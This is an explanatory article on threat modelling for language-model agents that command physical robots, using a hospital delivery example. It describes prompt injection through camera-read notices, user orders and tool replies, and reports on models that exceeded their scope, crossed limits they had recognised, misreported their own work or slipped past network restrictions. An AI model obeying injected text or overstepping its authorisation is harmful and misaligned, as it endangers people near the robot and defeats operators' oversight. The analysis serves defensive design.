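# Threat analysis for natural-language commands from language-model agents to physical robots

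## How does a language-model agent's command reach a robot?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling other software, known as tools. Some tools search a database or send a message, and others move a machine. *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) connected four language models to a wheeled robot, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, so that people could direct the robots by typing ordinary sentences.

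A direct operator command is one that an identified person gives to a robot's controller with no language model in between. Engineers have decades of practice in making such commands safe. A language-model agent adds steps between the person and the motors, and at each step the command can change or a stranger's command can enter. A threat analysis therefore has to start by tracing the command's route through these steps.

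In an example from *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), an authorised hospital operator asks a delivery robot to carry medicine package P1 from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. The order allows the robot to use the public corridor and its obstacle sensors, but not to enter private offices, record video, carry any other package, or go to any other station. Chepuri and Srivastava have so far tested their design on symbolic actions, without a robot or a simulator, so the mechanical steps described below come from other systems.

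### From the sentence to the tool call

The model receives the operator's command and usually other inputs, such as a list of tools, a map, camera images and earlier messages. It uses these to write a sequence of steps, such as driving to the desk, finding the package, gripping it, driving to the station and handing it over. This sequence is only text. To make the robot move, the agent has to express each step as a tool call, which is a structured request to software, with a name and parameters.

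The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for offering such tools to a model. An MCP server publishes a list of functions, and a client on the agent's side fetches the list and calls functions by name. According to *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills* (2025), a paper on manufacturing, the attraction is that nobody has to train the model on a particular machine, because the agent can look up at run time what the machine offers. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that fixes its parameters. Tools are "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its own reading of the situation. The specification says that a person "SHOULD" always be able to deny a call, which in technical standards is a recommendation, not a requirement.

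In MCP's format, and without the metadata that accompanies every request, the hospital order could look like this (the tool and parameter names are illustrative):

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "deliver_item",
    "arguments": {
      "object": "P1",
      "source": "pharmacy_desk_A",
      "destination": "nurse_station_101",
      "deadline": "14:30"
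    }
  }
}
```

Nothing in these arguments records where the destination came from. The model may have copied it from the operator's sentence or read it off a notice on the wall. Chepuri and Srivastava deal with this by having trusted software, the normaliser, rewrite every call as a fixed record:

*a* = (type, object, src, dst, θ, tool, prov, meta)

The fields src and dst are the source and destination regions, θ holds numbers such as speed, force and duration, and meta holds the planner, the version of the order, a timestamp and a digest of the evidence. The field prov records provenance, meaning which source supplied a command or one of its fields. The possible labels are operator, supervisor, trusted sensor, camera, audio, retrieved document, memory and the model itself. In the delivery, object is P1, dst is Station 101, and only an operator or a supervisor may supply dst. A label shows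 where a value entered the system, not whether the value is true. If a field is missing or ambiguous, the normaliser must refuse the call or ask for clarification; it must not pick the nearest match.

### Gateway, network and validator

The tool call next reaches a gateway, a program that accepts requests from agents and forwards them towards the robot. The gateway may run on the robot's own computer or in a distant data centre. The robot network consists of the gateways, message buses, cloud relays and other robots that a command may pass through before it reaches the robot that acts.

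Cardenas and colleagues built three routes into ROSClaw: a local connection with a delay under 1 millisecond, a WebSocket link (a web connection that stays open) with a delay of 5 to 10 milliseconds, and a peer-to-peer link with a delay of 20 to 100 milliseconds. The model takes 1 to 3 seconds to produce a call, so someone watching the robot could hardly tell from its delay whether the agent runs in the next room or abroad. At ROSClaw's speed limit of 1 metre per second, a robot covers one to three metres while the model is still working. That is too far if a patient steps into the corridor, so faster software has to do the steering.

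MCP keeps no session between calls, so if the delivery takes five calls, nothing in the protocol links the fifth to the first. The server can issue an identifier for the job, but under the specification that identifier is only a name, and a server that authenticates its callers should check their authorisation again at every call. In the July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol (2026) also began to require that calls sent over HTTP carry the kind of request and a name in their headers, so that a gateway can route or limit them without reading the body. The destination is in the body, so a gateway that reads only headers cannot tell Station 101 from Station 103 unless the server's designer also copies the destination into a header.

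A command should pass through a validator before it reaches the motors. A validator is software outside the model that allows or blocks a proposed command by fixed rules. Designers put it in different places. In ROSClaw, it inspects each tool call before the call is sent to the robot. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026), a design for lamps, locks and other small devices, puts it in a "Bridge" on the host computer. For robots, Chepuri and Srivastava propose a separate program between the planner and the software that executes goals, so that raw model output never reaches an actuator. The placement matters because a validator can't block a command that enters the route after it.

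An agent can continue after a refusal. When ROSClaw's validator blocks a command, it returns a reason, and the agent makes a new plan. MCP's specification likewise recommends that clients pass errors, such as an out-of-range value, back to the model so that it can correct the call and try again.

### ROS 2, the controller and the motors

Many robots run on ROS 2, the second generation of the Robot Operating System. ROS 2 is middleware, not an operating system. It provides libraries and conventions that a robot's programs use to exchange data. Each program, called a node, has a job, such as reading the laser scanner, estimating the robot's position, planning a route or driving the wheels. ROS 2's *Interfaces (topics, services, actions)* describes three ways for nodes to communicate.

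| Interface | Pattern | Can the sender cancel? | Use in the delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | One node publishes a stream, others subscribe; no reply | No | Position readings, wheel velocities |
| Service | One request, one prompt answer | No | Looking up a setting |
| Action | A goal, progress reports, a final result | Yes | Driving to Station 101 |

Two details of this scheme affect security. First, several nodes can publish to the same topic, so a wheel controller may receive velocity messages from more than one sender. Second, only actions have a built-in way to cancel. Nobody can recall a published velocity message, so stopping the robot takes another message or some other mechanism.

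For the drive to the nurse station, the gateway turns the tool call into an action goal consisting of two coordinates and a heading on the robot's map. The navigation software plans a path, steers around obstacles and sends a stream of forward speeds and turning rates to the controller, which drives the motors. The agent receives progress reports and a result. On ROSClaw's wheeled robot, the agent may also skip the navigation software and publish velocities itself. The validator then receives every velocity, whereas a navigation goal gives it only the destination.

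### Who is at the other end

A robot can receive the same goal under three quite different arrangements.

In the oldest route, an operator commands the controller directly. For example, a nurse picks Station 101 on the robot's screen, or a technician types the goal at a terminal. ROS 2 includes command-line tools that list the available interfaces, publish messages, call services and send action goals. Software can use these tools just as well as a person can. *OpenRUA* (2026) describes agents that operate robots through these existing tools, with no special interface for agents, so an agent can send the robot a message identical in every field to the one the technician would send.

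In the second arrangement, the operator speaks to a model that plans. Lee, Park and Kim (2026) tested this in a simulated warehouse in *Spatial and Semantic Reasoning for LLM-Driven Robot Navigation via MCP*. Their system gave the model an image of the robot's map, with axes and a grid in metres, and a file listing the description and position of each place the robot had visited. The model chose a goal and sent it through MCP to unmodified ROS 2 navigation software, which handled the path and the obstacles. When told to go to the smallest room, the robot reached it in 26 of 30 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 28 of 30 with GPT-5.5. In the failures, the model mistook a corridor for a room or misjudged the sizes. When told that there was a fire and to go to the tool for it, the robot reached the fire extinguisher in all 30 trials with each model, though the file already listed the extinguisher.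 The trials were few and covered only one simulated building, but they show that a robot can receive a well-formed goal, drive smoothly and end up in the wrong place without any attacker being involved. An operator who gave the order a minute earlier and is still nearby has a fair chance of noticing the error.

That chance shrinks when an agent, perhaps far away and with no person watching, sends the order over a network. Lee and Lau (2025) propose an interface for this case in *Robot Context Protocol (RCP)*. Its separate adapters for language models, other agents and human dashboards all translate their input into the same message format, and the messages travel over ordinary web connections to ROS 2. A client would send something like "execute /action/move_to" without knowing anything about the robot's internals. The uniform format is convenient for developers, but it also makes a person's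 click and an agent's plan look much alike on arrival, unless the system carries the sender's identity separately. The command may not start with a person. In Chepuri and Srivastava's model, the party entitled to give the order can be a nurse, the hospital's task-management service or an industrial scheduler. Such a service may instruct an agent, which instructs another agent, which calls the robot. A command's delegation chain is the list of parties through which its authority passed.

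### Threat model, trust boundary and prompt injection

A threat model specifies what an attacker can do, which parts of the system the defender relies on, and which outcomes count as a failure. Chepuri and Srivastava assume a powerful attacker who has full control of the language model and of every unauthenticated input (signs, speech, retrieved documents, stored memories). The attacker does not hold the operator's signing key and cannot alter the validator, the clock, the robot's position estimate or the motor controller. Any guarantee they prove holds only under these assumptions.

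A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a less trusted part of a system into a more trusted one, which makes it the natural place for a check. In Yang's design, the Bridge is the only trust boundary, and the devices behind it accept whatever arrives on the wire as already authorised. This keeps the devices cheap, but Yang acknowledges that it gives up defence in depth. Anyone who can write to the wire can bypass the Bridge's check, unless the installer has turned on the optional signature for each message.

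Prompt injection is text, speech or an image that a model takes as an instruction even though its source has no authority to give one. A language model receives the operator's order and the words on a notice the robot passes as parts of one input, and it cannot reliably tell the two apart. An injected instruction can make a chatbot give a bad answer or make the delivery robot drive to the wrong station.

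### What validation, approval and lockout are for

Validation catches commands that fixed rules can recognise as wrong. In Yang's example, someone asks a model to "raise the temperature to 72", and the model sends 72 to a device that expects degrees Celsius. The command is correctly formatted, but its effect is badly wrong. For a robot, it helps to separate two checks, both of which the drive to Station 101 has to pass. A safety check tests whether the action is physically acceptable in the robot's current state, for instance whether the speed is within limits and the path is clear. An authorisation check tests whether an authorised person or system has permitted this action for this task.

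Where rules are not enough, an approval gate holds a command until an authorized person releases it. The hospital system could show the operator the structured order, including the package, destination and permissions, and wait for confirmation before the robot sets off, as Chepuri and Srivastava propose. It could also hold a single later step, such as entry into a restricted ward, until a supervisor agrees. The reliability of an approval depends on what the person knows when giving it, and waiting for it delays the task.

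Lockout is for when no command should move the robot, even one that the validator or the approver would accept. The word covers three different states, and people who use it may mean only one of them.

Like an emergency stop, a latched stop halts hazardous motion and stays in force until someone deliberately resets it. It has to work without the agent's cooperation, so ROSClaw has a stop that halts the robot regardless of what the agent does. Parts of the machine may still have power after the stop.

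The older industrial meaning is isolated energy. Before reaching into the robot, a technician disconnects its power, padlocks the switch and keeps the key, then releases any energy left in springs, compressed air or a raised arm. Software cannot undo these steps.

Suspending a sender's access removes its right to command the robot. In AuthGuard-R, a register marks each order as issued, active, completed, revoked or expired, and the authorisation check rejects any further action under a revoked order. The robot stays powered and ready for other senders. Suspension alone does not stop a drive that is already under way. If the navigation software accepted the goal before the suspension, the robot can continue to Station 101 until someone cancels the goal or presses the stop button.

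## What changes when an agent, not an operator, gives the command?

A robot can receive the same goal from a nurse who taps Station 101 on its screen and from an agent that calls a delivery tool. The two threat models differ in what happens before the goal exists and who can notice that it is wrong.

A threat model can list very few actors when an operator commands the robot directly. One from the University of York, for an arc-welding cell, has only the operator, who assembles a part and puts it in place. *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues, 2019), a draft last revised in 2021, lists more actors and sorts them by whether they are human and whether they are close enough for the robot to hurt them. A teleoperator is human and remote. A cloud service that sends commands automatically is remote and not human, and a language-model agent would most naturally fit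 in that category. But the draft's example of such a service is a motion planner, which works out how to reach a goal. An agent may also choose the goal, possibly after reading text that strangers can write.

| Property | Direct operator command | Command from a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | The operator, who fills in or selects each field | The model, from the order and everything else in its input |
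| Whose authority it carries | The operator's own | The agent's own access, used on somebody's behalf |
| What the sender can see of the room | Everything nearby, or a camera view if the operator is remote | Only the images, maps and readings that software passes to the model |
| How fast and how often it commands | At a person's pace, during a shift | Every few seconds, at any hour, with new attempts after a refusal |
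| Whether the same order gives the same action | The same selection gives the same goal | Not reliably; a change of wording can change the action |
| Who answers for the result | Usually a named person and an employer | Unsettled between the user, the robot's maker and the model's developer |

The change with the widest consequences is who writes the command. The nurse fills the destination field by choosing from a list, whereas the model composes it from the order, the map, camera images, documents and stored memories, so anyone who can put words into one of those sources may have influenced it.

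An agent that serves a whole ward needs a login with access to every station, but any single order covers only one of them. The login therefore gives the agent far more authority than the order does.

The safety of a movement depends on the surroundings, so it matters what the sender of a command can see. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "move forward", which is harmless in open space and catastrophic near a cliff or a person. An operator in the corridor with the robot can look up from the screen to check. Looking up also protects against an older kind of attack. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (2020) lists five classes of attack on industrial robots, one of which falsifies the robot state that the user perceives, with injury to the operator as the listed effect. Unless a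 designer has given it a second view of the room, an agent that receives a false report of success cannot check the report and will base its next step on it.

An agent and a person take about the same time to send a single command. The models in ROSClaw took 1 to 3 seconds per call, and a person can tap a screen in that time. But an agent can keep up that rate without a pause, which would come to 1,200 to 3,600 calls an hour. If one call in a hundred were wrong, one agent would send 12 to 36 wrong commands an hour, more than any nurse does.

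Engineers rely on repeatability when they test. If the nurse taps Station 101 twice, the robot receives the same goal twice, even if it steers around different obstacles on the way. Huang and colleagues report research in which telling a robot to "pick up the red ball from the table" or to "grab the red ball off the table" could lead it to behave differently, although the two orders mean the same thing. An engineer who tests one wording therefore learns little about how the robot will respond to another. Language models handle such rewording well when they only produce text, which suggests that the problem arises when text is turned into action.

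In the opinion article *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) asks whether the blame for an injury falls on the user who gave the order, the company that built the robot or the firm that trained the model. He points out that the laws that seem to apply, such as product liability and consumer protection, have not yet faced such a case. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) shows why the question is hard to answer in practice. It models a ground robot that takes its plans from a language model in the cloud. No component in the modelled system keeps a tamper-evident log, so after an accident investigators could not tell whether the cause was the operator's instruction, the language model's plan, a sensor reading or network interference.

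### The usual threats are still there

The threats that applied to operators still apply when an agent gives the command. Moulard and colleagues scored each threat from 1 to 3 on five criteria (damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability), for a maximum of 15. The scores are the drafters' judgement, not measurements. Altering a message in transit and writing to a communication channel without permission both scored 15. Spoofing, in which an attacker poses as one of the robot's own components, scored 10.

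The remedies are also old. Components should authenticate themselves, and software should sign or encrypt messages and limit who may write to a channel. The robot also has to check that a command is recent, because an attacker can record a valid command and send it again later, when, as Nagaraja and colleagues note, it may no longer be safe. For example, yesterday's order to drive to Station 101 would still have a valid signature today, even if the corridor is now full of beds. All of these defenses work the same way whether a person or a model composed the command.

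Stolen credentials become somewhat more useful to a thief when an agent gives the commands. A thief with a nurse's login to the robot's screen can only pick from the listed stations, while a thief with her login to an agent can type anything, including text designed to bypass the model's limits. The agent also has its own keys, and Nagaraja and colleagues warn that an attacker who breaks into the host computer may find such keys unencrypted in memory.

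Two of the usual threats come from people who are entitled to give orders, namely insiders who misuse that right and users who make honest mistakes. Moulard and colleagues scored accidental misconfiguration by a user 15 out of 15, the same as deliberate alteration of a message. Nagaraja and colleagues group both kinds of person as the "malicious or unwitting user". Unwitting users become a bigger part of the threat when an agent gives the commands, because someone who pastes a supplier's delivery note into the chat without reading it to the end may give the model an instruction he never intended.

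### The confused deputy

The main new threat is that information the agent takes in while working can change its order, without a stolen password or access to the network. In Chepuri and Srivastava's hospital example, the robot's camera reads a printed notice that redirects deliveries from Station 101 to Station 103. The notice may be genuine, malicious or out of date. The model treats it as a change to the order and sends a well-formed call for Station 103 under the agent's valid login. Chepuri and Srivastava ran 240 trials of attempts to alter an order through untrusted text, speech or visual observations, and the language models made the change in 109 of them. The figure is preliminary, and results differed widely between the two models tested, but it is far too high to dismiss as a rare lapse.

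Security engineers call this pattern the confused deputy. A deputy is a program that acts for others while holding powers of its own, and it is confused when someone gets it to use those powers for a purpose they were not meant for. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use, so Tymshare's engineers gave it permission to write to any file in its home directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

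No check failed in this story, because the customer was entitled to run the compiler and the compiler was entitled to write to the directory. According to Hardy, the fault is that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources", the customer's and its own, and cannot keep them apart. It was supposed to use its own permission to write statistics and the customer's to write debugging output, but it could not tell the operating system which one to apply.

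The delivery agent is in the same position. It has its own access to every station on the ward, but the operator ordered only one delivery, to Station 101. When the agent reads the notice and calls for a delivery to Station 103, it uses its broad access to do something the order does not cover.

The ordinary protections all work correctly on that call, but they miss the harmful change because it took place inside the agent, before there was any message to protect. The login shows that the sender is the hospital's agent. Encryption has kept outsiders from reading the message on its way, the signature shows that nobody changed it after the agent signed it, and the timestamp shows that it is new. Stronger passwords or longer keys would not help, because the attacker never touches what they protect.

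Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found them inadequate. The compiler could refuse certain file names, but the billing file was not the only sensitive one, and some customers had good reason to write to that directory. The rules for opening a file grew until they contained fourteen logical operators, and each new clause either created a security hole or broke a legitimate program. Filters that look for suspicious phrases in a model's input have a similar weakness. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

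Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and carries the permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer without the right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it, and so could not get the compiler to write to it just by giving its name.

This works for a compiler because its programmer knows which lines of code serve the customer and which serve the company, but a language model has no such lines. David C explains the difference by comparing it with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the database behind it. Programmers can stop that attack by passing the text in a form that the database can never interpret as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation because it only predicts the next piece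 of text from all the text so far. He therefore calls language models an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that the risk can be reduced but perhaps never removed. This is an expert's judgement, not a proof, though Chepuri and Srivastava's trials give no reason to doubt it.

Suppose the agent holds two capabilities, one for a delivery to Station 101 and one for another patient's delivery to Station 103. A notice could still cause the model to use the wrong one. To prevent this, either software outside the model must choose which capability to use, or the agent must hold only the capabilities the current order needs.

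David C also relays a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The rule suits an assistant that reads e-mail, but a delivery robot reads its surroundings all the time. Under a strict reading, the robot would stop at the first sign, because a person who can tape paper to a wall has no right to command it. Chepuri and Srivastava apply the idea field by field. The model only makes proposals, and authority remains in the order the operator signed. The planner may use text from the camera to learn that a door is closed, but not to replace the signed destination.

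David C's most useful advice for a threat analysis is to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call. For the hospital, the analyst would list the agent's tools and ask whether the hospital would let any visitor who can put up a notice use each one. The same exercise covers instructions from another agent. If a scheduling agent reads a poisoned document and then asks the delivery agent to change route, the delivery agent receives a request from a known agent with a valid login and cannot see that the request originated in the document.

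### Orders with more than one meaning

An agent can also send the robot to the wrong place when nobody has attacked it, because orders in ordinary language leave a good deal out. In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army, Freestone attributes the difficulty to two features of natural language. It is ambiguous, since most words have several meanings, and it depends on context, since words such as "this", "here" and "she" refer to whatever the speakers have in view or have just mentioned. Programming languages are designed to avoid both. Each symbol has one meaning, and the programmer must state everything the machine needs.

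A nurse using the robot's screen has to choose between Station 101 and Station 103 herself, because the list has no entry for "the station by the lifts". If she gives that description to an agent instead, the model chooses for her. The resulting call specifies one object and one destination, Station 103, so a validator cannot detect that the model had to guess between two stations.

Chepuri and Srivastava's design would stop ambiguous orders before they are signed. "Bring the package to the office" would not be signed until the operator had identified one package and one office. An order to "inspect the room" is ambiguous in a subtler way, because it doesn't specify whether the robot may record video, store the images or send them over a network. The system should ask about these permissions and highlight them when the operator confirms the order.

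Freestone lists similar practices that soldiers have long used: standard vocabularies, fixed formats for orders, and readback, in which the receiver repeats the order so that the sender can correct it. Showing the nurse the structured order before the robot leaves is a readback. It lets the nurse catch a wrong value in a field that the form displays, but not an omission. If the form has no line for recording, the nurse will confirm the order without learning that the robot may film.

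Freestone goes further, arguing that systems commanded in natural language would be unsuited to high-stakes tasks even if they became as reliable as communication between people. This claim seems too strong for a delivery in which a person confirms a few fields and fixed rules restrict the robot to the confirmed values. It is more persuasive for open-ended orders such as "tidy the ward", where no short form could list everything the operator takes for granted. A readback also doesn't catch errors the model makes later, as when a model mistook a corridor for a room in Lee and colleagues' warehouse trials.

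### Agents that exceed their scope

Even without an attacker, an agent can fail by misreading an order. It may also understand the order correctly but do more than it permits to finish the job. Nagaraja and colleagues list this as excessive agency. The software that dispatches commands carries out skills that the model calls but the task does not require, because nothing checks those calls against the task.

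The clearest recent case involves software rather than robots. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests it also failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model could continue a task without asking for permission and sometimes turned to external tools or services even when that could be unsafe. Both accounts draw on a Wall Street Journal report and give no rates, so they show that OpenAI considered the fault serious enough to cancel a release, but not how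 common it was.

For robotics, Jain's explanation of the cause is more instructive than the cancellation itself. According to Digital Trends, she told the Journal that the new model had become better at not giving up halfway, and that it is hard to keep an agent within its permissions while still letting it push through obstacles. A hospital wants that persistence when a trolley blocks the corridor, but it doesn't want the robot to take a short cut through the isolation ward or the agent to ask the building's door system to unlock a door. Nobody has shown that GPT-6.1 Astra would behave like this with a robot, but the pressure to finish is the same, and obstacles in corridors are common.

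There is some evidence that an agent can recognize a limit and still cross it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, in simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes runs in which the model recognized that an action was outside the permitted scope but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had expressly forbidden it. In some tests it did so after the testers had told it that anything not listed was out of scope. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have suspected that it was in a simulation. Even so, the result counts against relying on the wording of an order to constrain an agent, since the agent can read the limit, and even restate it correctly, without obeying it.

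Catching such behaviour afterwards may be too slow for a machine that moves. In a separate incident on 20 September, an agent using a different OpenAI model was supposed to work offline but got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. At 1 metre per second, a delivery robot covers 900 metres in 15 minutes, enough to deliver the package and leave.

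### Operators fail too

Human operators are not a safe standard of comparison either. A nurse near the end of a night shift can tap the wrong station, and Freestone notes that misunderstandings between trained people have sometimes ended in catastrophe. A person can also believe a false notice, although the nurse, unlike the model, knows that a piece of paper on the wall does not have her supervisor's authority. Chepuri and Srivastava did not measure how often people would have redirected the package in the same situations, so there is no human figure to compare with their 109 out of 240.

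Operators who act in bad faith are even harder to guard against. Chepuri and Srivastava's proofs don't cover malicious authorised operators, and they concede that if an operator confirms the wrong destination, their system will enforce it. The agent does little to raise or lower the risk from an insider with a valid key.

An agent is in one respect easier to supervise than a person, because its proposals exist as text before anything moves. Software can compare each proposal with the order, record it and hold it back, all without tiring. An operator with a joystick decides from moment to moment, and no log contains her reasons. Chepuri and Srivastava's design records every decision to accept, reject or ask for approval, along with the sources of the fields concerned, so an investigator could later see that the new destination came from the camera. Refusals can also reveal an attack, since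 an attacker usually needs several attempts to get the wording right. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls as an early sign.

This advantage exists only where someone has built the rules and the log. A designer can also put them behind the nurse's touchscreen, so part of the benefit comes from structured commands and not from agents. Software outside the model also has to keep the log. GPT-6.1 Astra's other fault was unreliable reporting of its own work, and an investigator who had only the agent's account of a delivery could not tell whether it was true.

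## Where along the path can a command be corrupted?

An attacker can change a command at many points between the nurse and the motors, and a defence at one point does not protect against changes made after it. In April 2026, Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha published a systematic search for these points in a ground robot that gets its plans from a language model in the cloud. They drew the routes that data can take through the system, marked where each route crosses a trust boundary, and asked what an attacker could do there.

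### Data flow diagrams and STRIDE

Such a drawing is a data flow diagram. *Threat Modeling*, an article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues on Microsoft's method, describes its four kinds of element. Processes are running programs, data stores are files and databases, data flows are data in motion, and interactors are the people and outside systems at the ends of those flows. A dotted line marks a trust boundary.

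Drawing the diagram carefully exposes some mistakes. One rule from Hernan and colleagues is that data cannot pass from a person's head to a disk without a program in between. A diagram in which the nurse's order goes straight to the delivery robot's wheels breaks this rule by omitting the programs in which the order can change. Hernan and colleagues also warn that an attacker doesn't have to use the official software. The hospital's app may offer only permitted stations, but the server still has to handle any text an attacker sends.

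Microsoft sorts threats into six types, whose initials spell STRIDE. These types give the questions to ask about each element, and each type violates a different security property. The table gives examples from the hospital delivery.

| Threat | Property under attack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A thief logs in as the nurse |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone on the network changes Station 101 to Station 103 |
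| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A user denies having sent an order, and no record proves otherwise |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An outsider reads the map of the ward |
| Denial of service | Availability | Someone jams the robot's wireless link |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A visitor's account gains the right to send the robot into a restricted ward |

The threats that apply depend on the type of element. A program is open to all six. Data in motion or in storage is open to tampering, disclosure and denial of service. People and outside systems are open to spoofing and repudiation.

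Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha use these rules but organise the search by interaction. At each place where data crosses a trust boundary, they examine the data flow together with the programs or people at both ends. Connections need examining because, as Hernan and colleagues admit, checking components one at a time cannot prove a system secure. Two components that each resist spoofing may be open to it once joined. Joining systems often breaks an assumption that one of them was built on.

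Prompt injection fits STRIDE only loosely. When a robot reads a notice on the wall, nobody has altered a stored file or a message on its way. Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha file prompt injection mainly under tampering, which is defensible because the plan ends up changed. But the usual remedies for tampering are signatures and encryption, and neither helps against a notice. They therefore give every threat a second label, which records the kind of attack:

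- Conventional threats are the familiar ones from computer security, such as stolen passwords, intercepted messages and flooded connections.
- Adversarial threats mislead the robot's perception. For example, a specially designed pattern can make an image classifier overlook a person or a barrier.
- Conversational threats act through the language model. They include prompt injection, but also unsafe plans that the model produces without any attacker.

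### Two boundaries and six crossings

The modelled system has two trust boundaries. One surrounds the edge server, a computer near the robot that runs the user interface, assembles the prompts, processes images and sends commands. The other surrounds the robot. The language model, which runs in its provider's data centre, is outside both boundaries, as are the user, an external camera and any online services the system consults. In the hospital, the edge server might be a machine in the basement, and the external camera might belong to the building's security firm, which the robot's engineers do not control.

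Data crosses these boundaries, or bypasses them, at six places. The table gives one main threat for each.

| Crossing | Main threat | Category | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and edge server | An order contains malicious instructions in ordinary language | Conversational | The model may set aside its safety rules and plan a dangerous movement |
| Edge server and cloud model | The model returns a well-formed but unsafe plan, and the server forwards it | Conversational | The robot may, for instance, drive at full speed in a confined space |
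| External camera and edge server | An attacker replaces the video feed | Conventional | Real obstacles vanish from the description of the scene, or false ones appear |
| Online services and the server or model | A service returns a reply with hidden instructions | Conversational | The model builds the instructions into its plan |
| Edge server and robot | An attacker on the wireless link alters a command or resends an old one | Conventional | The robot makes a movement that is wrong or no longer safe |
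| Robot and surroundings | Deceptive signs, patterns or signals mislead the robot's sensors | Adversarial | The robot detects a free path where there is none |

Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha consider the plan returned by the cloud model the most consequential flow in the system. The robot cannot work without this plan, but they treat every reply as potentially unsafe, even if no one has compromised the model.

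The request sent to the model can also expose sensitive information. It combines the task details, a description of the scene, the session history and the safety rules, and the provider may store it. A hospital that sends such a request for every step of every delivery gives an outside company an ongoing record of activity in its corridors. Someone who obtains the safety rules or the list of tools can plan a better attack, because these reveal the robot's capabilities and limits.

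An attacker can do harm on the wireless link without forging anything. If jamming cuts the connection and the robot has no fail-safe, it may continue its last action indefinitely. How bad this is depends on the command. Moulard and colleagues recommend designs that tolerate a lost connection, and contrast orders to go to a position with orders to hold a velocity. A robot sent to a position can finish the drive and stop by itself, while one holding a velocity keeps rolling until something intervenes.

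Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha's central finding is that different categories of threat meet at the same crossings, and that one attack can pass through several crossings. This makes the six crossings harder to defend than if each category had its own. For example, a thief with a nurse's password, a conventional threat, can type malicious instructions into her chat with the agent, a conversational one. Hernan and colleagues suggest dividing the work among specialists, so that a networking team, for instance, looks into disclosure on network connections. But a networking team and a machine-learning team could each finish its own checklist and still miss this combined attack. The standard catalogues of attacks have a similar gap. ATT&CK covers conventional attacks, ATLAS covers attacks on machine learning, and the OWASP Top 10 covers language-model applications, but none fully describes how these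 combine in a robot.

The list also has to change with the robot. If the language model runs on the robot itself, nobody can intercept the prompt on a network, but all the processing depends on one small computer. A drone is harder to tamper with by hand than a ground robot, but its radio link is longer and false satellite-positioning signals are a bigger danger to it.

### A malicious order from a user

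Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha trace three attacks from the point of entry to the robot's movement. The shortest starts with an order from a malicious operator, or from someone who has taken over an operator's account. The user interface checks only that the order is in the right format. The edge server adds the session's history, the safety rules and a description of the scene, and sends everything to the cloud model as one prompt. If the malicious text overrides the safety rules, the model returns a plan that heads for an obstacle or into a restricted area. The server looks up each step in its library of skills and sends the matching commands to the robot.

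Every program in this chain does its own job correctly, but none checks whether the plan is safe. The chain lacks independent semantic validation, in which software outside the model examines what the plan would do before the robot carries it out. Without it, safety depends entirely on the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, and the attacker words the order to get past that training.

The attack succeeds only if three things happen. The attacker has to deliver the instruction (D), the model has to turn it into an unsafe plan (U), and every later check has to miss the plan (M). The probability of an unsafe action is therefore

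P(unsafe action) = P(D) × P(U | D) × P(M | D, U)

In the modelled system the last factor is 1, because there is no later check. Nobody has measured the other two for this system, but suppose the model turned half of the malicious instructions that reached it into unsafe plans. Without a check, all of those plans would reach the wheels. A check that stopped nine unsafe plans in ten would let only 5 per cent of the instructions through, but an attacker who made twenty independent attempts would still have about a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one past it.

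The system that Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha chose to draw lacks a check, but robots with a validator, such as those connected through ROSClaw, have one. An engineer can use the chain to test a particular product. If nobody can identify the program that would stop the plan, the product has the same gap.

### Text in a camera's view

In the second attack, the attacker places text in view of the external camera, which requires no account or network access. A vision encoder, a program that converts images into a form the language model can use, produces a description of the scene that includes the attacker's words. The edge server puts this description into the prompt next to the nurse's order, and the model may follow the attacker's words as if they were part of the order.

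The system is vulnerable when it converts an image into language, because it has no safeguard at that step to stop words in the camera image from acting as instructions.

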